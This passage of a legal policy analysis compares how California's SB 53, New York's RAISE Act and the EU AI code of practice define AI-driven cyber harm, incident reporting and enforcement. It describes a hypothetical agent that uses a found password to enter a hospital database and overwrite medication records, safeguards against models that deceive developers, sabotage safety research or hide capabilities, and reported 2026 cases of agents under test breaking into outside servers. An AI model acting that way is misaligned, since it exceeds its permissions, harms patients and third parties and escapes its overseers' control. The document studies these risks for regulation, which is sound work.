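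This supports a disclosure law better than it supports a narrow list of incidents. The working group modelled its proposal on reporting systems in other fields, which collect "near misses" as well as actual injuries. Airlines and hospitals learn from near misses because disasters are rare. A state that hears about an autonomous cyberattack only after it has cost $1 billion will get very little evidence. SB 53 has other channels, including the published frameworks, the reports that come with new models and the confidential summaries on internal use, but in all of them the company reports its own assessment of its models. Only the item on deception requires it to describe a real event that has not yet done harm. The Secure AI Project praised a "tightly defined set" of incidents, but it was describing the July list, which still included any theft of weights.

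The third argument was that the law would place little burden on responsible companies. Anthropic, which had asked for major changes to SB 1047, told the committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and contrasted this with the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". It also argued that without a law, a developer under competitive pressure might "dial back" its safety and disclosure programmes, and others might follow.

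SB 53 would regulate Anthropic, which said it already met the rules it was endorsing, so its letter is good evidence that the burden was light but poor evidence that the rules were sufficient. In the letter, Anthropic also defended the bill as a whole and did not address the difference between autonomous and assisted cyberattacks. Testing for assisted attacks would have added little to the burden, because some companies were already doing it, and the extra work would have come from reporting.

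Defenders of a short list of incidents can also argue that the state should not collect reports of every security failure at an AI company. A report may describe a flaw that nobody has yet repaired, so a collection of them would be valuable to attackers. The Chamber's coalition warned in September that the Office of Emergency Services would have to keep what it received safe from "cybercriminals, foreign adversaries, or bad actors". The coalition was objecting to the summaries on internal use, but its point applies at least as strongly to reports of intrusions. Legislators had already partly addressed the problem. The act exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised totals and summaries each year. Those protections weaken the case for a short list, since the office has to be able to keep secrets however long the list is.

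Legislators also tried to avoid duplicate reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, rule or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict, and a developer can then comply with that instead. The July text had no such provision. In August, Lehane (2025) wrote to Newsom about the subject on OpenAI's behalf, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. The final act extends the option only to federal rules, so reporting an incident under the EU's code would not meet California's requirement.

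### Cyber thresholds that companies write themselves

SB 53 covers some cyber risks indirectly, through the thresholds that companies set in their own frameworks. Large developers must comply with their frameworks, so they can now be fined for breaking a promise that was voluntary in 2024.

The committee added the thresholds in July, and one of its examples was a cyber threshold from Google. Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model set off an early warning for a "critical capability level", which Google defined as the ability to "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks" and cut the attackers' costs by a factor of ten or more. The committee reasoned that published thresholds would let outside experts run the same tests and check a developer's claims. Google's threshold covers help to human attackers, which the statutory definition later left out.

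The act's text doesn't settle whether a company's promise about assisted attacks would be binding. The act defines a frontier AI framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and an attack that a human directs is not a catastrophic risk under the cyber item. A company accused of breaking such a promise could therefore argue that the promise was never legally part of its framework. The attorney general could answer that the company had published it in the document the act requires.

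Companies can also set their own thresholds very high. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The financial figure is more than a hundred times SB 53's. OpenAI added that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. Even so, thresholds based on losses that large may miss a model that could do $2 billion of damage, which SB 53 treats as a catastrophe.

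Watchdog groups had begun checking whether companies followed their own safety policies before the law required compliance. As Newsom signed SB 53, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that AI Lab Watch had accused Elon Musk's company xAI of breaking a safety policy that was only weeks old. The accusation had no legal consequence under the act because the duty to comply did not start until January 2026, but a similar accusation could have one once the duty took effect.

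### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs computer code, on 5 February 2026. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, wrote that it was a solid advance over rival systems but raised unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The model's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, called it the first launch the company was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was applying the safeguards for that level anyway.

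Those safeguards mainly targeted misuse by customers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page says that the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal passwords, and that automated monitors send suspicious traffic to a less capable model, GPT-5.2.

Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The accusation concerned a different set of safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI's framework also requires protections against a model that goes rogue, for example by deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said the framework required these protections for any model with a High cyber rating, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

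OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra protections were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the model's safety report. It also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It had relied on substitute tests and on the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

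The critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped international rankings for completing tasks on its own. The group said that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

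OpenAI's position is weaker on timing than on substance. OpenAI may have intended the framework to be read this way, since a model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less able to sabotage anyone. But it explained the rule in a safety report published with the product, when the rule should have governed the decision to release it. The act would have let OpenAI amend the framework itself, since a developer may do so at any time if it publishes any material change and the reason for it within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

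The act excuses misleading statements that a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. That would probably help OpenAI if the attorney general accused it of misdescribing its compliance. The act does not excuse a failure to comply with the framework on the same grounds, so a case about compliance would depend on what the framework meant. The attorney general would not have to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could cause a billion dollars of damage or attack anyone without supervision.

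The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the "millions of dollars" that Nolan mentioned would require several violations. On 10 February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July 2025 the committee proposed independent audits, which would have required an outside auditor to identify any passage in a developer's protocol that was too unclear to show whether the developer had complied. The audits would not have begun until 2030, and legislators removed them from the bill in September.

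## Crimes as the measure of AI harm: New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill whose definition of harm referred to crimes but didn't mention cyberattacks. This crime-analogy definition covered anything a model did on its own that would be a crime for a human, if the damage was large enough. A few weeks later, California's legislators turned to the phrase "assist in a cyberattack".

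Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, a New York State Senate press release, describes the bill's target more plainly as "automated crime".

### The definition that the legislature passed

The New York State Senate's bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set two alternative thresholds for "critical harm": 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or "damages to rights in money or property" of $1 billion or more. A large developer must have caused the harm, or materially enabled it, by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The harm also had to come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or a model's own conduct. Conduct counted if the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and a human who did the same would have committed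 a crime under New York's penal law that "requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". Soliciting or aiding and abetting such a crime also counted.

California's SB 1047 had used the same phrase about intent, recklessness and gross negligence, but also included a separate clause on attacks against critical infrastructure. New York's bill had no such clause, so a cyberattack counted only if it qualified as a crime.

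If a person used a model to inflict harm, the bill would count the harm as the developer's doing only if the developer's activities were "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm". The person's conduct also had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer had to have been able to prevent or reduce it through "alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols".

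This rule matters most for weapons, since a person usually releases the nerve agent. An attack that a hacker directs step by step is already outside the definition, because the hacker's direction is human intervention. But if a thief copies a model from a badly guarded server, tells it to rob banks and walks away, the model acts alone and the thief is the intervening human. The harm would probably count, because the developer's storage of the model made the theft possible, thieves predictably want such models, and better security would have stopped this one. The harm wouldn't count if the developer's security had been as good as anyone could reasonably expect.

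### New York's computer crimes

The computer offences are in article 156 of the penal law, which the unofficial digest *New York State Law* reproduces. The main ones are these.

| Offence | What the person does | Mental state | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of a computer | Uses or accesses a computer, service or network without authorisation | Knowingly | Misdemeanour |
| Computer trespass | The same, either to further a felony or gaining access to protected "computer material" | Knowingly, with intent to further a felony in the first case | Felony |
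| Computer tampering, fourth degree | Gets in without authorisation and alters or destroys someone else's data or program | Intentionally | Misdemeanour |
| Third degree | The same, and the damage exceeds $1,000 or the data is "computer material" | Intentionally | Felony |
| Second degree | The same, and the damage exceeds $3,000, or altered medical records lead to serious physical injury | Intentionally; recklessly as to the injury | Felony |
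| First degree | The same, and the damage exceeds $50,000 | Intentionally | Felony |

Third-degree tampering also covers people with certain earlier convictions and people who tamper in order to commit a felony. "Computer material" means medical records, confidential government records about individuals, and business information that gives its owner an advantage over competitors.

These definitions clarify some cases that the word "cyberattack" leaves open. "Access" includes communicating with a computer, so a model that maps a company's network without breaking in may already be committing unauthorised use, if it knows it has no permission. Tampering also depends on permission, so a model that accidentally disables a bank's payments during a test the bank ordered hasn't committed it.

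The bill's wording didn't fully fit these offences. According to the general definitions published by the New York State Senate, the state's penal law has four guilty states of mind: intentionally, knowingly, recklessly and with criminal negligence. The bill omitted "knowingly" and added "gross negligence", which isn't one of the four. Tampering qualified because it requires intent, but it was unclear whether unauthorised use did, because it requires only knowledge. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who knowingly breaks into a computer is at least reckless, but the offence doesn't require recklessness.

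The gap would matter for an attack that floods a hospital's network with traffic until it stops working. Such an attack need not alter any data, so it might amount only to unauthorised use, unless the attacker was trying to commit a felony such as extortion.

### A worked example: an agent in a hospital's records

Suppose a billing company asks an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to reconcile its accounts with a hospital's. Some totals don't match. With nobody watching, the agent finds a password in an old email, enters the hospital's patient database and overwrites medication records until the numbers agree. Over the next week nurses give patients the wrong doses, and 120 people suffer serious injuries.

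The first step is access without authorisation. The hospital never gave the agent permission to enter the database, but the offence also requires the intruder to know that it lacks permission. A "clinical staff only" notice on the login page would be evidence that the agent knew. If the agent had instead run a program to get round a security measure, that would be "presumptive evidence" under article 156 that the access was unauthorised.

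The agent then altered data, which is fourth-degree tampering if intentional. Because the data were medical records, the offence rises to the third degree even if no patient is hurt. FindLaw's copy of *Computer tampering in the third degree*, dated January 2026, still contains this rule. The injuries could raise the offence to the second degree, but only if the agent was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of them and consciously disregarded it (New York State Senate, *Computer tampering in the second degree*). Damage above $50,000 would make it first-degree tampering regardless of what the agent thought about the patients.

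With 120 serious injuries, the crime would also be a critical harm. With 80 it would not, although the offence would be the same.

Intent is the easier mental state to establish. The New York State Senate's *Culpability; definitions of culpable mental states* defines acting intentionally as having a "conscious objective" to cause a result or engage in the conduct. For tampering, the objective need only be to alter the data. A human clerk who overwrote the records to make the totals agree would meet that test without wishing anyone harm.

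Recklessness is harder, because it depends on what the agent was aware of, and the bill didn't say how to decide this for a model. One method is to imagine a human clerk who had the same instructions, saw the same screens and typed the same commands, and to ask whether a jury would convict. Juries already infer human defendants' intent from what they do, and the bill's phrase "if committed by a human" seems to suggest this approach. But the verdict depends on what the imagined clerk believed. Overwriting those records was reckless if the clerk realised that nurses rely on them, but probably not if the clerk took them for test data. Whoever applies the test still has to decide which clerk the agent resembles.

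The other method is to examine the agent. Its log might contain a line noting that the fields control dosage, followed by the command that overwrites them. Engineers could also rerun the task with and without a warning about patients to see whether the warning makes the agent stop. This is better evidence than courts usually have about a person, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its actions. It still doesn't show that a model is "aware" of anything in the penal law's sense. The law defines an act as "a bodily movement" and conduct as an act or omission with "its accompanying mental state", so on a literal reading software is incapable of either.

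The problem is smaller in practice. The attorney general would bring a civil case against the developer rather than prosecute the model, and a civil case requires less proof than a criminal trial. Before release, the developer would only have to judge whether the model might behave this way, which it could test without a theory of machine minds.

The answer changes if the hospital had given the agent access and told it to tidy the medication table. The agent's actions would not be tampering, since it had permission. They would count only if they were reckless, because recklessly injuring someone is assault in New York. If the agent was unaware of the danger, the same 120 injuries would probably not count. The crime analogy therefore leaves out many pure accidents, although an agent that misunderstands its instructions is at least as plausible a danger as one that breaks in.

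### Arguments for and against borrowing from criminal law

The main advantage of measuring harm by crimes is that legislators have already defined them. Article 156 specifies what access is, when it is unauthorised and which data get extra protection. The drafters of an AI law don't have to predict how models will attack, because the hospital case is tampering whether the agent used a stolen password or a previously unknown flaw. The approach also covers non-digital harms, such as fraud or arson, without listing them.

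A definition that refers to the penal law changes whenever legislators amend that law. FindLaw's 2026 copy of the third-degree tampering statute includes a clause on falsifying COVID-19 vaccination records that the older digest lacks. Under the RAISE bill, that clause would automatically have become part of an AI developer's obligations. It would hardly ever have mattered, given the $1 billion threshold, but it shows that automatic updating has a drawback as well as a benefit, because a legislature thinking about vaccine cards could change AI companies' duties without noticing.

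The breadth of the trigger is a more serious drawback. Testers looking for biological risk know roughly what to ask a model, but a developer told to look for any crime requiring intent has to consider the whole penal law, nearly all of which is irrelevant to catastrophes. The bill also referred only to New York's penal law, so federal hacking statutes did not count, and the trigger's meaning would have varied between states if others had copied the method using their own codes.

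The analogy works well for deliberate intrusions, where the offences are clear and intent to alter data is easy to infer. It is less useful when the harm comes from a mistake, because the result then depends on mental states, and there is no agreed way to identify these in a model.

### Hochul's rewrite

New York's governor can agree to sign a bill in return for changes that legislators then pass as a separate bill, called a chapter amendment (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed an unusually large one. Her draft crossed out the whole RAISE bill and replaced it with a near copy of SB 53 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025).

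Legislators took the draft as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a veto looked likely, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). Julie Samuels, head of the trade group Tech:NYC, argued that matching California would create a national standard without action by Congress. Bores and Gounardes wanted California's law to be a minimum that New York would improve on.

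Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just launched an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. In *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Lapowsky quotes an anonymous source whose "gut reaction" was that the fund had scared the governor. Hochul's spokesperson said that the governor judges bills on their merits.

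Hochul signed the bill on 19 December after the two sides compromised. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that the sponsors had recovered two provisions. Companies would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, and to explain in detail how they "handle" risks, where Hochul's draft had said "approach". The compromise dropped the ban on releasing unsafe models. It also dropped coverage of developers with large computing budgets but little revenue, and of models trained by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. Bores said the result proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". In IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Hochul called it a "unified benchmark" with California.

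The crime definition isn't among the disputed points listed in these reports. It seems to have disappeared because the governor replaced the whole text, not because anyone had argued against it.

### What New York gained and lost in March 2026

The amendment that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 took over SB 53's list, which names cyberattacks and four crimes.

| Text | Crimes that count | Cyberattacks | Casualties or losses |
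|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Separate clause, for critical infrastructure only | Mass casualties or $500 million |
| RAISE, June 2025 | The same, under New York's penal law | Only as crimes | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion |
| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Named, but not defined | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |

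New York's amended act states more clearly that hacking counts, and it doesn't require attributing intent to a model. The flood of traffic that shuts down a hospital's network now fits easily. The casualty threshold is lower, so the hospital case would count with 51 injured patients instead of 100. Harm can now also qualify when a model evades its developer's or user's control, and the amendment removed the rule on intervening human actors.

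Most of the coverage New York lost after the June 2025 bill was for crimes other than computer offences. Suppose a refinery lets a model run its equipment, and the model deliberately runs the machines until they burn out, doing $2 billion of damage. In New York, intentionally damaging someone else's property is criminal mischief, which the June 2025 bill would have covered. Criminal mischief is not one of the four named crimes, and the damage may not count as a cyberattack, since the refinery gave the model access. A lawyer would have to argue that the model had evaded its user's control. Manslaughter is also missing from the list, so reckless killing would have to qualify as assault or be covered in some other way.

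Some of the terms borrowed from another state's code fit awkwardly with New York's penal law, which generally calls theft larceny and treats extortion as one way of committing it. A court would have little trouble translating them, but the crime analogy was attractive because crimes have settled meanings, and those meanings are less exact for borrowed terms. The amended text also no longer says whose criminal law decides whether conduct is a crime.

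The loss matters more for near misses. If the hospital had noticed the altered records before anyone took a wrong dose, the June 2025 bill would have required the developer to report it as long as the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The amended act uses SB 53's list of incidents, so the developer would not have to report the event unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

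The amended act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement the law "as needed". These rules could presumably fix the wording by defining "cyberattack", perhaps with the definitions of access and authorisation in article 156. By late November 2026, the state had opened a portal for developers to register and the attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If the office doesn't define "cyberattack", the enforcement unit will have to choose a meaning the first time it brings a case over an attack by a model.

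## The case for counting the capability itself: the EU code of practice

American state laws tie their cyber duties to a disaster of a certain size that a model causes largely by itself, while the European Union ties its duties to what a model can do. A developer there must address its model's hacking ability even if the likely damage is well under a billion dollars and a person would direct the attack.

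The basis for counting the capability itself is Article 3 of the AI Act, which defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or harm to such things as public health and safety, and must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

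Recital 110, in the act's preamble, gives "offensive cyber capabilities" as one example of the risks lawmakers had in mind. These include the ways a model can help someone find a vulnerability, exploit it or use it in an operation. Recitals guide how an act is interpreted but impose no duties, so the working definition came from the code of practice.

### What counts as cyber offence

Appendix 1.4 of the code's final text, reproduced as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that every signatory must examine. One is cyber offence, which covers risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". A model can do this by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. The code's examples are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational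 use and attack scaling.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in remote-access software, which lets a company's engineers log in to its systems from elsewhere. Rail operators in a dozen countries use one such product to maintain the computers that run their timetables. With the model's help, a gang that could not write an exploit itself might break into one operator, and a skilled group that could already break into one might reach operators in all twelve countries in a night. The model would lower the barrier to attack in the first case and increase the impact in the second, and either effect is enough for the capability to count.

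The risk would count even if the gang chose the targets, checked the model's advice and typed every command. Nobody has to show that the attack would injure more than 50 people or cost $1 billion. The target doesn't have to be critical infrastructure, which the definition gives only as an example.

The words "large-scale", "sophisticated" and "significantly" limit the definition. It clearly excludes a model that helps a teenager guess a neighbour's password. The code sets no numerical threshold for any of these words, so it is less clear whether an attack on three rail operators would count as large-scale, or whether a simple attack repeated a thousand times would count as sophisticated.

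The code does list the ability to operate autonomously and the level of human oversight among the things that can make a model dangerous. If the model attacked the rail operators without anyone asking, the developer would probably also have to consider "loss of control", another of the four risks.

### From the risk to the release decision

A signatory must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. For most dangers, it must first decide whether they are systemic, but the code requires it to treat cyber offence as a systemic risk in every case. The developer in the rail example can't leave cyber offence out by arguing that its model is meant for office work.

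The developer then writes scenarios describing how the harm might happen. One might describe a gang using the model to lock up timetabling systems and demand payment, and another might describe a hostile state using it to reach signalling equipment. The code lets the developer choose the number and detail of the scenarios, as long as they are "appropriate".

The developer then tests the model. It might build a copy of a rail operator's network, leave the remote-access flaw in it, and record how often the model gets in. It might also run an uplift study, one of the code's example methods, which compares how far novices get with and without the model. The tests must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could. If a gang could give the model hacking tools and several attempts, the testers must do the same. They also need access to a version with the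 fewest safeguards, since a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked that time.

The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an existing model that meets the code's conditions, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

The developer uses all this to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can pair a range of probabilities with a range of losses in euros, or it can be a rating such as "moderate" or "critical". The assessment can therefore include financial losses, but they don't determine whether one is required.

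Next come the risk tiers, levels that the developer defines by what a model can do. For cyber offence tiers are compulsory, whereas for a risk outside the code's list of four a company may use other criteria. They must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developer might set three:

- the model finds flaws that are already public;
- it writes working exploits for new flaws when an expert guides it;
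- it breaks into the copied rail network from start to finish without help.

The developer must also estimate when it expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached.

Suppose the new model reaches the middle tier and gets most of the way through the copied network. The developer has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and the code requires a safety margin because attackers may have more time than the testers had and someone may find a way around the safeguards. The developer may therefore have to treat a model that just misses the top tier as if it had reached it.

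If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It might train the model to refuse requests for exploits, monitor customers' requests, or give the model to the rail operators' security teams before anyone else. The safeguards must withstand attempts to trick or retrain the model, and they must suit the way the developer plans to release it. This matters most for a developer that wants to publish the weights, since users can then remove the refusals. After adding safeguards, the developer repeats the assessment.

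The code comes closer than any enacted state law to SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, although under the code the company judges the risk by its own criteria.

The developer explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report includes all test results that matter to the risk and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's output from each relevant test. It is normally due by the day of release, and the developer must generally update it every six months for its most capable models.

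### How the wording changed

The Commission published drafts of the code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. All four versions listed cyber offence as a risk. The first draft's entry was short and close to the recital, covering offensive cyber capabilities such as finding or exploiting vulnerabilities. Read literally, it would have included almost any model that can program well, since looking for flaws is part of writing sound software.

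By the March draft, the entry covered capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, which brought it closer to the act's definition of systemic risk. The wording about lower barriers and greater impact seems to have been added last. The recital mentions lowering barriers only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the final code uses nearly the same wording for those weapons and for cyberattacks. That summer, California legislators treated the two risks differently, keeping expert help with weapons in SB 53 and removing help with cyberattacks.

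The chairs who led the drafting credited feedback from "providers, civil society, and independent experts" but didn't say which group had asked for which of these changes. Narrowing the entry to large-scale attacks helped developers, and adding language about lower barriers probably suited people worried about novices.

### Why the drafters chose capability, and what critics answer

The practical argument for this approach is that tests before release can measure a model's skill but not the cost of an attack. The Future of Life Institute made the same argument against SB 1047's damage floor. Whether an attack on the rail operators would cost €200 million or €2 billion depends on factors outside the model, such as the operators' backups, the time of year and how long the trains are stopped.

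The code also rests on the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific data is not a reason to delay action. Signatories agree to consider current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. This approach suits hacking skill, which can rise a tier from one model release to the next.

Critics object that the wording is vague. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. For cyber offence the complaint has some force, because careful lawyers could disagree about when a barrier to entry is "significantly" lower. In cases of doubt, signatories must interpret the list of risks in good faith, considering how likely and how severe the harm would be and the act's definition. The tiers also have to be measurable, so each company has definite thresholds to test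 against, but not the same ones as its competitors.

More than a year after the code was published, the European Commission was still explaining parts of it. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers how companies should divide responsibility for risk among their managers and boards, a less contentious subject than what makes an attack sophisticated. It concentrates on the measure that the Commission found most in need of clarification.

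The full process is a real burden, taking weeks of expert work for each leading model. The drafters reply that few companies would bear it. The chairs wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. They also warned that the act's 10^25 threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better test. Whether the duties stay limited to a few companies therefore depends on a decision that the drafters didn't control. The code itself also reduces the burden. A company needn't repeat assessments that are still valid, small companies may report in less detail, and a model no more dangerous than one already assessed can go without outside testers.

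The hardest objection to answer is about the discretion companies have. They write the scenarios, draw the tiers, choose the safety margin and decide whether the result is acceptable. A developer that wants to release its model can define the top tier so that the model falls short of it. The drafters can point out that the company has to justify all this to the AI Office in unredacted documents. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues also state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act. The AI Office could therefore find a company's tiers too lenient even if the company had followed them.

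That only works if the office has staff with the expertise to judge. In July 2025 the chairs said that the Commission's AI safety unit should grow to 100 staff, and that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026). In September 2026 the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments so it would not have to rely on companies' accounts, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relayed a report by the German technology site Heise.

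### Reporting a serious incident

Article 55 of the act also requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code turns this into deadlines that depend on the kind of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
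| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. If a gang uses the model to break into a rail operator in March and police trace the exploit to it in June, the deadline falls in June. The company must report even a reasonable suspicion that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. It must also look for incidents itself by reviewing sources such as police and media reports. It must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

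These rules cover much smaller attacks than SB 53, under which a cyberattack that hurts nobody usually has to cost more than $1 billion before anyone must report it. In the rail example, the developer could have to report within five days even if the gang only copied the operator's maintenance records. If the gang stopped the trains, the two-day deadline might apply, but this is uncertain because the disruption must be "irreversible" and most rail stoppages end. If the two-day deadline didn't apply, the developer would still have to report within five days.

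The code's rule on cybersecurity breaches is open to challenge because the act's definition of a serious incident does not list them. That definition, as set out by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers death and serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code added breaches, but its glossary gives priority to the act's definitions wherever the act defines a term. A company whose model stole some files could argue that there was no serious incident and so no deadline. The Commission could answer that stolen data is serious harm to property, or that the theft infringed people's right to privacy. DLA Piper adds that industry has criticised many of the definition's terms as undefined or vague.

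Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face but that the act may not cover future incidents. The Commission has published a template that makes reporting easier, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes its assurance that a report is no admission of wrongdoing. But the template doesn't settle which events companies must report.

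The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Companies don't have to report near misses separately, but they must consider them when identifying risks. If a near miss undermines a company's case that its model is safe, that is a reason for the company to revise its report to the AI Office. The regulator may therefore hear of a failed attack on the rail operators, but later and only if the company thinks the attack changes the assessment.

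### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on these models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The summer's intrusions by models under test came just before that date. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reported that a Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the Hugging Face incident. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that officials said a week later that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them before going public.

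The office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on the 26th. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the requests went to some developers of the most advanced models. The questions covered how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor a model's use after release. Separate requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright.

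Most of this is about guarding the model and checking the company's work. Monitoring is the most directly relevant to cyber offence, since it is how a developer would notice a customer asking for a way into a rail network. Virkkunen's summary did not mention test results for hacking skill or the tiers companies had set, though the letters may have included questions about them. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55, which includes the duty to assess such risks.

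A company that ignores a request risks a fine only after the Commission sends a second request, Euractiv reported. The Commission can also test a model itself or order specific measures. Fines for breaking the rules on these models can reach 3 percent of annual turnover, and in extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled.

Incident reporting soon produced a dispute. In September, independent researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that the company had filed no formal incident report. The article inferred that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident"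 narrowly, and said the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. If the researchers were right but the attempt failed, it was arguably a near miss, and OpenAI could have left it unreported without missing the code's deadlines.

On 14 October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's intrusions, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying in Dublin that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". She listed the same subjects as in August, so these requests may be the same letters. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, called the step an investigation and noted that lawyers dispute whether the act covers these cases at all.

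Their doubt is about timing, because the intrusions happened during internal tests. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official told Euronews that the act could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

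The official's reading is plausible, since a test that reaches another company's live servers goes beyond the laboratory. It is also easier to defend for a model already on sale, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved, apparently was. The code commits signatories to manage systemic risk during development as well as after release, but a voluntary code can't extend the act to events that the act exempts. When Hardwareluxx reported on the requests, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

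## Cyber harm in other laws and proposals

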